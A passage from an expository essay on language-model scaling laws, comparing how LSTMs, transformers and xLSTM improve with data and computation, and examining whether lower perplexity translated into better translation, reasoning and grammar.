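Neither study measured how fast a design improves with more text, because each dataset had a fixed size. Melis and colleagues did use two sizes of network, and on both word datasets NAS gained about twice as many nats from the larger size as the other designs did. This could mean that NAS improves faster with size, but it was also behind the other designs at the smaller size, and results from two sizes on corpora this small are better evidence about regularisation than about scaling. Poor tuning can easily look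 like a weakness of the architecture, and this applies equally to later studies in which the LSTM loses.

### Why shuffled sentences could hide a difference

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, differs from all of these networks in how it uses earlier text. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into a fixed number of memory cells. Collins and colleagues found that recurrent networks can hold about one number from their input per hidden unit. A transformer keeps a separate set of vectors for every token in its context. To predict the next token, its attention layers compare the current position with all the earlier ones and combine information from those that seem relevant.

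In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained LSTMs and transformers on web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters outside the embeddings. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of each stretch as well as the transformers did, but not the later ones. For a transformer of a given size, the loss fell as a power law in the token's position, and it fell faster for larger transformers.

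The Baidu team measured its language-model slopes on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are short and shuffled, so almost every word has little related text before it. The transformer's main advantage is in predicting words that come later in a long passage, so these results would have shown little of it even if the team had included a transformer.

Using longer contexts could change how fast the loss falls with more training text, as well as how low it is for a given amount. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, more training text lowers the loss by letting a model learn from words further back. A network that cannot use distant words would miss part of that gain, and it would miss more as the training text grew.

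Only a comparison on the same text and tokens can show whether architecture changes the slope, and the published exponents come from different setups. Kaplan and colleagues reported a data exponent of −0.095 for transformers, against Baidu's −0.066 for recurrent word models. The transformers predicted pieces of words in connected text, while the recurrent networks predicted whole words in shuffled sentences. A change in what the model predicts can account for a difference of this size, since Baidu's recurrent character models had exponents of about −0.094 on the same benchmark as its word models.

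Kaplan and colleagues found that design mattered little among transformers. At a fixed parameter count, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs and transformers directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, with the same tokens, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For each amount of computation, they took the lowest loss that a network of any size reached. They then subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the rest.

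They also built a "retro" transformer, which undid four improvements made since 2017, to the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Network | Exponent against computation | Cut in removable loss from ten times the computation | Computation needed to halve the removable loss |
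|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | −0.067 | 14% | 31,000 times |
| Retro transformer | −0.089 | 19% | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |

Several years of improvements to the transformer barely changed the slope of its curve, but moving from the LSTM to even the retro transformer changed the slope a lot. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as the steeper curve's does in the invented example.

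The LSTM's exponent of −0.067 and Baidu's −0.066 measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Baidu's relates the whole loss to the amount of text, while the LSTM's relates the loss above a floor to computation. With the floor added back, the fitted LSTM curve falls from about 5.3 to 4.8 nats as computation grows tenfold within the tested range, an exponent of about −0.04. This is close to the −0.039 that Baidu's two-layer LSTMs give after conversion to computation. The modern transformer falls from about 4.7 to 4.2 nats over the same range, an exponent of about −0.05. The LSTM in this comparison therefore improved about as fast as LSTMs had in 2017, which makes it less likely that bad training was the only reason it lost to the transformer.

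Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings might make LSTMs scale better, and that they had little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them. Their LSTM points also fit a power law less neatly than their transformer points. One of the settings let the LSTM's error signal pass back through only 32 tokens at a time in training, while the transformer could learn from connections across the full 128-token sequence. That could make it harder for an LSTM to learn to use distant words.

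Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a shallower slope, although Baidu had found equal slopes for two and four layers. Converting to computation makes the two findings easier to reconcile, because it gives Baidu's four-layer LSTM a slightly shallower slope too. But neither difference is large enough to rule out an effect of tuning.

The evidence that LSTMs and transformers improve at different rates is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much computation the difference saves at large scale. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and extrapolating the curves magnifies any error in the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 scale, which is about 100,000 times the scale of their experiments. They estimate a factor of 3,360 for all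 the improvements they considered. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes were 25% smaller or larger, that total could be anything from 485 to about 36,000.

Gundlach and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech audio, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) saw little change in exponents across architectures in machine translation.

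### A recurrent network that keeps pace

The LSTM's shallower slope does not seem to be a property of recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process all the positions of a training text in parallel. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Most runs used a context of 8,192 tokens.

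Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every level of computation they tested, but the two improved at nearly the same rate as computation increased. They fitted power laws to models trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and repeated this for several ratios. The exponents relating loss to computation were −0.046 to −0.047 for xLSTM and −0.047 to −0.050 for transformers, so ten times the computation cut the loss by 10 or 11% in either case.

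These fits have no floor, so their slopes are not comparable with the exponents of −0.067 and −0.093. Leaving out the floor also makes slopes look more alike than they are, though it could hardly hide a gap as large as the one between the old LSTM and the transformer. If anything, it slightly understates the transformer's advantage here, because when two designs approach the same floor, the one with the lower loss has less left to remove and its fitted curve looks a little flatter.

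Much of xLSTM's advantage comes from needing less computation. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the context length, while that required for xLSTM's recurrent layers grows in proportion to it. An xLSTM can therefore have more parameters for the same amount of computation. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best models of each kind by size instead of computation, both kinds fell close to a single line. Collins and colleagues similarly found that recurrent designs do about equally well at equal parameter counts.

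Beck and colleagues include developers of xLSTM, and they trained both kinds of network with a recipe derived from one for xLSTM, which may have favoured xLSTM. Such a bias would affect the claim that the curves are parallel less than the claim that xLSTM's curve is lower. They also cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which other architectures whose computation grows in proportion to context length scaled about as well as transformers.

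xLSTM is a long way from the LSTMs of 2016. It alternates its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does, and differs from a transformer mainly in how it combines information from different positions. It does show that a network can read text through a recurrent memory and still improve about as fast as a transformer.

The 2017 claim has held up for changes of depth, gating and training algorithm, with small exceptions that may reflect tuning. It has also held up in later comparisons between older and newer transformers and between transformers and xLSTM. The best available evidence is against the claim for the change that mattered most in practice, from LSTMs to transformers, though that evidence comes from small models. The advice from Hestness and colleagues to choose architectures on small datasets was riskier than it looked, since the transformer's advantage in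 computation nearly quadrupled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

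## Whether the trend could be projected beyond the tested range

By the end of 2017, recurrent language models had improved with almost every increase in size and text that anyone had tried. The step from there to the claim that further scaling would keep paying needs four premises:

1. The gains came from scale and not from other changes made alongside it.
2. The trend continues past the largest models and datasets tested.
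3. Someone can get the data and computation that the trend calls for.
4. Lower loss brings abilities that people want.

All four have to hold. The experiments provide the evidence that scale caused the gains, and that evidence is strongest where only size changed. Showing that lower loss means greater ability requires a different kind of test. The other two questions, whether the trend would continue and what resources that would take, require forecasting, and the Baidu researchers gave numerical estimates for both.

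### Reasons to expect the trend to break

A model's loss cannot fall below a limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and in 2017 nobody knew what that limit was for English. Hestness and colleagues had seen such a limit only on toy problems. They suggested using people's error rate on the same task as a rough guide, since a model that still does worse than people probably has room to improve.

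In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess an English text letter by letter, and used their guesses to set bounds on its uncertainty. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness and colleagues chose targets near Shannon's lower bound of 0.70 bits per character and 2.48 nats per word. The best models they listed had losses of 1.30 bits and 3.37 nats. If Shannon's estimate was about right, the loss could still fall by almost half for character models and about a quarter for word models. But the lowest achievable loss on the benchmark is probably higher, because its shuffled sentences provide less context than the connected prose Shannon's volunteers read. A plateau on the benchmark would therefore not have shown that language models in general could no longer improve.

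Difficulty with training was a more immediate worry. Both the language models and the translation models had drifted above the trend on their largest subsets. Some networks with poor starting weights or settings did no better than guessing on amounts of data from which others learned well. The team's largest models often ran out of GPU memory, and the longest runs took six weeks. Still, the difficulty seemed practical, because better settings had closed much of the gap and Shazeer's team trained networks with 137 billion parameters in the same year.

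Hestness and colleagues advised treating a departure from the power law as a sign of deeper problems with the data, the model or its training. But a team that follows this advice strictly can never discover that the law has ended, because it will always blame the settings. The power law is testable only if the search for better settings ends at some point, which in 2017 was when the GPU time ran out.

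Enlarging a model also brought diminishing returns on a fixed corpus, but in the Google models, adding experts kept helping for longer when there was more text. This suggested that larger models alone would not sustain the trend, but it did not rule out further gains for anyone who could keep finding new text. Whether the trend could be projected further therefore depended on the supply of text and computation.

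### What the trend would cost

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* contains the most explicit forecast of the period. Hestness and colleagues took the learning curves of 2017 and ran them backwards, from a target loss to the amount of text needed to reach it. For word models the calculation is

(3.37 ÷ 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100

so the target needs about 100 times the text. The best model size grows as the amount of text to the power 0.68, which makes the network 100^0.68, or about 23, times larger. Computation per word grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For the running time they assumed a chip much like Nvidia's V100, with a peak of 15.67 trillion operations per second, working at up to 80% of that peak and with unlimited memory.

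| | Word model (LSTM) | Character model (recurrent highway network) |
|---|---|---|
| Best loss at the time | 3.37 nats per word | 1.30 bits per character |
| Target loss | 2.48 nats per word | 0.70 bits per character |
| Text in use at the time | 768 million words | 3.48 billion characters |
| Text needed | 77 billion words | 3.4 trillion characters |
| Parameters needed | 23.8 billion | 146 billion |
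| Memory for one training step | 272 gigabytes | 1,703 gigabytes |
| One pass through the text on one chip | 84 years | 9,600 years |

The speech and image targets needed only about three months per pass on the same chip.

The weakest assumption is that the power law has no floor. Hestness and colleagues used a formula that never flattens to project to targets close to the estimated floor for English, where a real learning curve should flatten. A curve with a floor of 1.5 nats would have been hard to distinguish from a power law with no floor in the 2017 experiments, but it needs about 600 times the text to reach 2.48 nats, rather than 100 times.

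The projections also extend far beyond the data. The largest subset on the word curve held about 310 million words, and the target is 250 times that size. For characters, the target is about 24,000 times the size of the largest subset, although the measurements spanned only a factor of 400. Extrapolating this far magnifies the effect of rounding the exponent. With the printed value of −0.092, the character formula gives about 840 times the text, not the published 971. The word figure is a reasonable order of magnitude if the floor is low, but the character figure is little more than an illustration.

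Finally, the times are for one pass through the text. The LSTMs of 2016 needed 50 to 100 passes through the benchmark to reach their final scores. A network might need only one pass through a corpus a hundred times larger, but the learning curves came from networks trained until they stopped improving, and one pass may not be enough to reach that point.

Hestness and colleagues also worked out how to cut the word model's training time to about a week per pass. Adding a projection layer like the one in the 2016 LSTMs reduced the estimate from 84 years to 2,707 days, even with a larger vocabulary. Modeling the chip's memory cache more realistically raised it to 4,671 days. They then divided each batch among 512 copies of the network and spread each copy over four chips so that it would fit in memory. Training would then take 7.2 days per pass on 2,048 chips, with the chips doing useful arithmetic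 at only 14.5% of their peak rate. The largest LSTM of 2016 had used 32 GPUs and the largest mixture of experts 128, so this was a large increase, but one that a rich company could afford.

Shazeer's team trained on 100 billion words from Google's news archive in 2017, so there was already more than enough text to meet the word target. According to Hestness and colleagues, Google had also said it wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

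Within a few years the industry had passed these quantities. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) described Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training Chinchilla took about 50 times as much computation as one pass of Baidu's projected word model would have. The forecasters were right that language would need far more data and computation than images or speech, and the "84 years" estimate did not mean that such training was impossible. Chinchilla's results don't confirm the losses they predicted for an LSTM with 23.8 billion parameters, because Chinchilla is a transformer that predicts pieces of words in other kinds of text.

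### Larger networks in fewer steps

One way to make large models affordable would be for them to learn faster. In a short paper of 2018, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, set out to disprove the belief that larger models must take longer to train. They split training time into the number of steps and the time per step, and counted the steps each network needed to come within 1% of its lowest validation loss. Their formula was

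steps ≈ a × D^k₁ ÷ M^k₂ + b

where D is the amount of data, M is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that depend on the task and the design. More data means more steps, and a larger network means fewer. The constant b is there because the benefit eventually runs out, and past some size a larger network saves no more steps.

Whether this saves anything depends on k₂. Ardalani and colleagues describe the number of steps as reciprocal to network size, which means a k₂ of about 1. Doubling the network then halves the number of steps, but each step takes twice the arithmetic, so the total arithmetic stays the same. Training time falls only if the hardware can do the larger step in less than twice the time. That is plausible for small networks, which leave much of a GPU idle. In one test with a character model, the total time did fall on an existing GPU. Larger networks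 would need several chips working on one model, and Ardalani and colleagues urged hardware designers to prepare for that.

That character model trained on only 0.01% of the benchmark, or about 350,000 characters, with networks of up to roughly ten million parameters. A network that large can memorise so little text quickly, which makes its validation loss reach its lowest point early. The lowest loss stayed nearly the same as networks grew past their best size, so stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. But the team kept the batch size and learning rate fixed, and these may have suited some network sizes better than others. The word models trained on at most 10% of the benchmark, the amount at which the 2017 study began to have trouble with large networks. There was therefore no evidence yet that large models train in fewer steps at the sizes where this would have mattered most.

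The projection turned out to be largely right. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger transformers reached a given loss in fewer steps and on less text than smaller ones. The LSTMs of 2016 had already shown signs of this, since the largest scored 34.7 after ten passes through the benchmark, while a network with a core one-sixteenth the size never got below 43. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using a fixed budget of computation to train a very large model and stopping long before it has finished improving.

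### How fast a model should grow with its data

That recommendation depends on how a team should divide its computation between a larger model and more text. The 2017 Baidu study found that the best size for two-layer LSTMs grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69. Kaplan and colleagues published two similar exponents, 0.73 and 0.74, but all three describe different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the studies agree.

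Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of training text and looked for the network with the lowest validation loss, regardless of how much compute it took to train. They used no dropout, so overfitting determined the best size.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues asked how much text a transformer of a given size needs to keep the harm from overfitting small. They found that text should grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.74, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times the text. Written in Baidu's form, size grows as text to the power 1.35. The model could therefore grow faster than the text, whereas in Baidu's 2017 results the text had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out this contrast.

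Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a given amount of computation grows as computation to the power 0.73, while the amount of training text grows only as computation to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues made the same kind of estimate in 2022, using more than 400 transformers, and obtained exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 for model size, which implies that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

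The table converts the four results to common terms. For the two results obtained without holding computation fixed, the last column is calculated by assuming a constant number of passes through the text.

| Result | Held fixed | Growth in parameters for ten times the text | Growth in parameters for ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Amount of text | 4.9 times | 2.6 times |
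| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Harm from overfitting | 22 times | 3.8 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Computation | about 500 times | 5.4 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Computation | 10 times | 3.2 times |

In the last column, the figure for the 2017 LSTMs is closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' than to Kaplan and colleagues'. This is partly luck, because the Baidu team didn't study how to allocate a fixed compute budget.

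Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues did address this question, but they disagreed, mainly because they trained their models differently. Training normally lowers the learning rate step by step, and a model does best when the rate reaches its low point just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for most of their runs and measured the loss at intermediate points, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They then tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same computation but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text.

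The 2022 rule also raises doubts about the model size in the 2019 forecast. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while Baidu's projected word model had about 3 words per parameter. If the same balance suits LSTMs, which nobody has shown, a team with that much computation should have trained a much smaller network on more text. It was therefore easier to continue the trend than to do so efficiently, and for several years after 2017 the best-known advice on allocating computation was wrong.

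### OpenAI's loss record in 2026

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so for years outsiders could not check whether the trend had held. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record of pretraining losses for the models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any further training for particular uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

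On a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses aren't comparable with the 3.40 nats per word from 2016, because code is more predictable than news and tokens are often shorter than words.

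The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, plotted by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal model that was still unreleased.

This is good evidence that prediction did not plateau between the LSTMs of 2017 and the models of 2026, at least for code. Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* but would like to see the losses plotted against training computation.

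Without that plot, we can't test whether the results follow a power law. A power law relates loss to data, parameters or computation, but OpenAI's chart relates it to dates. If computation grows by the same factor every year, a power law predicts that loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the drop in nats gets slightly smaller each year. It would not predict a sevenfold acceleration.

As a rough calculation, suppose loss has no floor and falls as computation to the power −0.05, about the slope that transformers have shown on web text. Starting from 0.90, a drop of 0.022 in a year takes 1.6 times the computation, while a drop of 0.156 takes about 45 times. The exponent for OpenAI's code could well be different, which would change both multiples, but no exponent would make them equal. Either computation began to grow much faster in 2026 or something other than computation changed.

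Data, models and training methods were also improving across the field. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved benchmark scores as much as using 12 times the computation, and better models and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times. If OpenAI's data and methods improved too, each point in its record lies on a different curve. A line through those points measures the company's progress, whereas Baidu's line measured the effect of changing scale with the recipe held fixed.

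The timing may also reflect delays at OpenAI. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the 2026 models used two years of research and idle computation all at once. If so, the fast period is partly a return to an older trend. A detail in thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, fits this account well. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had already scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. So greater size was still lowering the loss during the flat years, but OpenAI mostly wasn't releasing models that used it.

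The measurement may exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026. OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Thezvi doubts that, and a measurement error would have to be large to produce a sevenfold difference.

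Other evidence is still thin. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This curve also plots loss against dates, and it also falls. Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling study, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His projection differs from Baidu's because it depends on new ideas, whereas Hestness and colleagues recommended scale as the route that did not. Pachocki also has no estimate of how low the loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with the measure, all drawn from the post, and one is that this floor is unknown.

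## Whether lower perplexity meant greater ability

People who argued for further scaling also assumed that a model with a lower loss can do more. Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2016 that better language models "often (although not always)" improve the systems that use them, such as speech recognisers and translators. Over the next three years, several groups tested large LSTMs on translation, question answering, pronouns and grammar. Most scores went up, but some hardly changed, and nobody could have predicted which from perplexity alone.

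### What an average can hide

Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and nearby words make most of them fairly easy to predict. Suppose a 100-word medical report ends with the name of a rare disease, which a good reader could work out from the symptoms. An old model gives each of the first 99 words a probability of 0.50 and the disease a probability of 0.01. One new model raises the 99 ordinary words to 0.52 and learns nothing about the disease. Another leaves the ordinary words alone and raises the disease to 0.50. Their gains in average loss are

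99 × ln(0.52 ÷ 0.50) ÷ 100 = 0.039 nats

ln(0.50 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.039 nats

Both models cut perplexity from 2.08 to 2.00, but only one of them can make the diagnosis.

Perplexity is calculated from an average over all words, so it can also barely change when a model's grammar improves. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a verb that should be plural but follows a singular noun, and a model gives the two forms equal probability. Learning the rule would reduce the loss on that verb by 0.69 nats. Averaged over a hundred sentences of 27 words, the reduction is about 0.0003 nats per word, which would lower a perplexity of 30 by less than 0.01.

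The fall in perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 in 2016 was far too large to come from a few such cases. The LSTMs must have become better at predicting many words, but finding out what this enabled them to do required other tests.

### Rare words and invented news

In the 2016 paper, Jozefowicz and colleagues' best LSTM had its widest lead over the 5-gram model on the rarest words. This is encouraging, because rare words include many of the names and technical terms that carry much of a news story's information. But the 5-gram model is based on counts of word sequences, and without a comparison to a smaller LSTM, the result doesn't show which words benefited from the extra size.

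The team also generated sentences with an ensemble of its LSTMs that had a perplexity of about 26. The team discarded short and politically incorrect sentences and printed six of the rest without further selection. Nearly all read like real news. One begins "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach from noon to 2pm", although Hever Castle is in the English countryside. Another says that coffee and cacao can do no harm to the body. A third has three footballers, all of whom had played for Chelsea, facing Barcelona at Chelsea's ground.

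The networks had evidently learned which names belong together, but not how to keep their statements true. Their training did little to encourage accuracy, because a false sentence adds no more to a language model's loss than a true one whose words are equally likely.

### Translation

Translation models of this period were language models that predicted each word of a translation from the words before it and the sentence being translated, so they had a perplexity too. Researchers judged the finished translations by their BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures what share of the machine's one- to four-word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same sentence, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

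In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer's team modified GNMT, Google's translation system, by cutting its LSTM layers from 17 to 5 and inserting two layers of up to 2,048 experts each. The parameter count rose from 278 million to 8.7 billion, while computation per word fell from 214 million to 85 million operations.

| Test | Perplexity, GNMT | Perplexity, with experts | BLEU, GNMT | BLEU, with experts |
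|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, public data | 2.79 | 2.63 | 39.22 | 40.56 |
| English to German, public data | 5.25 | 4.64 | 24.91 | 26.03 |
| English to French, Google's own data | 2.87 | 2.69 | 35.56 | 36.57 |

Perplexity and translation quality improved together in all three tests. They also improved together as training continued. The first model in the table scored 40.35 after three days, at a perplexity of 2.69, and 40.56 after six days.

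In a further experiment, the team trained one model on twelve language pairs at once. Perplexity fell by 19%, from 4.14 to 3.35, and BLEU rose for eleven of the pairs, by as much as 5.84 points for Korean to English. For English to Korean, BLEU fell from 18.41 to 16.62, a drop that the average perplexity did not reveal. They attributed the drop to overtraining, because the training data repeated the few examples of the rarer pairs many times.

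One version of GNMT had further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of whole translations. On the public French test, this raised perplexity from 2.79 to 2.96 but still improved BLEU from 39.22 to 39.92. The loss rose by 0.059 nats, the same amount by which the experts had lowered it. On the German test, the same training made both measures worse. Lowering the loss was therefore a good way to improve translations, but training directly for translation quality could also improve them, even while the loss rose.

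### Reusing a language model for other tasks

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) used a language model trained on news sentences to help with tasks it had never trained for. The model, ELMo, had half the dimensions of the best LSTM of 2016 throughout, with 4,096 memory cells in each of two layers. One set of layers processed each sentence forwards and another processed it backwards. After ten passes through the One Billion Word Benchmark, ELMo's average perplexity was 39.7, much worse than the larger network's 30.0.

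For each word of a sentence, ELMo produces three vectors, one from its input layer (h₀) and one from each LSTM layer (h₁ and h₂). A separate network for the task learns how to mix them:

ELMo vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. The task network receives the result alongside its usual word vector, and ELMo's own weights stay fixed while the task network trains.

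| Task | Score without ELMo | Score with ELMo | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph | 81.1 | 85.8 | 25% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.0 | 88.7 | 6% |
| Labelling who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17% |
| Linking phrases that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 | 10% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 90.2 | 92.2 | 21% |
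| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 51.4 | 54.7 | 7% |

The second and last rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, which is lowered by both missed answers and wrong ones. All six results were records for a single model.

ELMo's gains are strong evidence that learning to predict words teaches a network things that are useful for other tasks. On the Wikipedia questions, ELMo added 4.7 points, while an earlier method that took its vectors from a translation system had added 1.8. The gains are much weaker evidence that lower perplexity helps, because Peters and colleagues reported them for only one size of language model. They came closest to testing this when they trained ELMo a little further on text from the task at hand. In some cases this considerably lowered its perplexity on that text and also improved the task score.

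### Trophies and suitcases

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave their language models a harder test, in which the models had to answer questions without any training on the task. The questions were Winograd schemas, in which the system has to decide what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Replacing *big* with *small* changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone can't determine it.

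Their method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and picks the one that makes the rest of the sentence more probable. Here it compares the probability of "is too big" after *the trophy* and after *the suitcase*. Scoring only the words after the candidate keeps a rare word like *trophy* from being rejected merely because it is rare. With one network, this scoring raised accuracy from 53.8% to 56.4%.

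The networks closely followed the best design of 2016, and most had two layers of 8,192 memory cells. Guessing gets half of the 273 questions right, and the best earlier system had scored 52.8%. Ten networks averaged together scored 61.5%, and fourteen scored 63.7%. With so few questions, the standard error is about three points, so the single network's lead over guessing could be chance, but the averages' lead is unlikely to be. Still, someone who knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 63.7%.

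Trinh and Le saw signs of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". In 115 of 178 correct answers, the two words that had most influenced the choice included the decisive one, such as *big*. Walid S. (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that methods based on data could not be serious models of such reasoning. A score this close to chance supports neither view. It shows that the networks had picked up a little of the relevant knowledge, but not how much more they would gain from a lower loss.

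### Grammar that the 2016 model got wrong

The most direct evidence against equating perplexity with ability came from the 2016 model itself. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, however many words come between them. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is *are*, although the nearest noun, *cabinet*, is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call such a misleading noun an attractor. They gave language models the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences and checked whether the models assigned the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

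Most such sentences are easy. A network that saw only the nouns, in order, still chose the correct verb form about 95% of the time. A small LSTM language model with 50 units got 6.8% of sentences wrong overall, but 32.6% of a sample with one attractor. The researchers then tested the best single network of 2016, released by Google, which had almost 2,000 times as many parameters. It got 28.5% of the same sample wrong, and with four attractors it did worse than a rule of always answering "singular". Another 50-unit LSTM, trained only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, got 17.6% of sentences with four attractors wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word was not enough to teach this kind of grammar.

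The comparison was a little unfair to Google's model, which had trained on news, while the small model had trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences. The researchers had also replaced rare words in the small model's text with labels that show whether a noun is singular or plural, which Google's model didn't have. Even with these disadvantages, 28.5% was not a good result for the best language model in the world at the time.

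Two groups soon showed that the conclusion was too broad. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) trained a 350-unit LSTM to predict words and tuned it carefully. According to a summary by Jia (2019) in a Stanford blog post of the same name, its error rate was 3.0% with one attractor and 13.8% with four, compared with 70% for the 50-unit model with four. A design that builds up phrases explicitly reduced the four-attractor rate to 9.4%. An LSTM trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark had a 20% error rate with four attractors, so training on news text can't be the main reason Google's model failed.

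The other reply is stronger because it measured perplexity and grammar in the same networks. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs with up to 650 units per layer on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They tested the networks on real sentences and on nonsense versions in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model can't solve the nonsense versions by knowing which nouns usually go with which verbs. In Italian they also tested native speakers.

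| Italian | Perplexity | Correct, real sentences | Correct, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 147.8 | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| LSTM that sees five words at a time | 62.6 | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| LSTM with unlimited context | 45.2 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Native speakers | | 94.5% | 88.4% |

Models with lower perplexity handled grammar better, both across these three kinds of model and within one kind. Gulordava and colleagues trained 68 LSTMs per language with different settings, and those with lower perplexity chose the right form more often. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English, so perplexity accounts for 30% to 61% of the variation in accuracy. Gulordava's group also tested their English LSTM on sentences from Linzen and colleagues, where it made far fewer errors than Google's model. They suspected that careful tuning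 made the difference but left the exact cause open.

Perplexity was therefore a fair guide to this ability among similar networks trained on the same text, but not between Google's model and the others, because their perplexities came from different text and vocabularies and were not comparable.

### How much text human-level grammar would need

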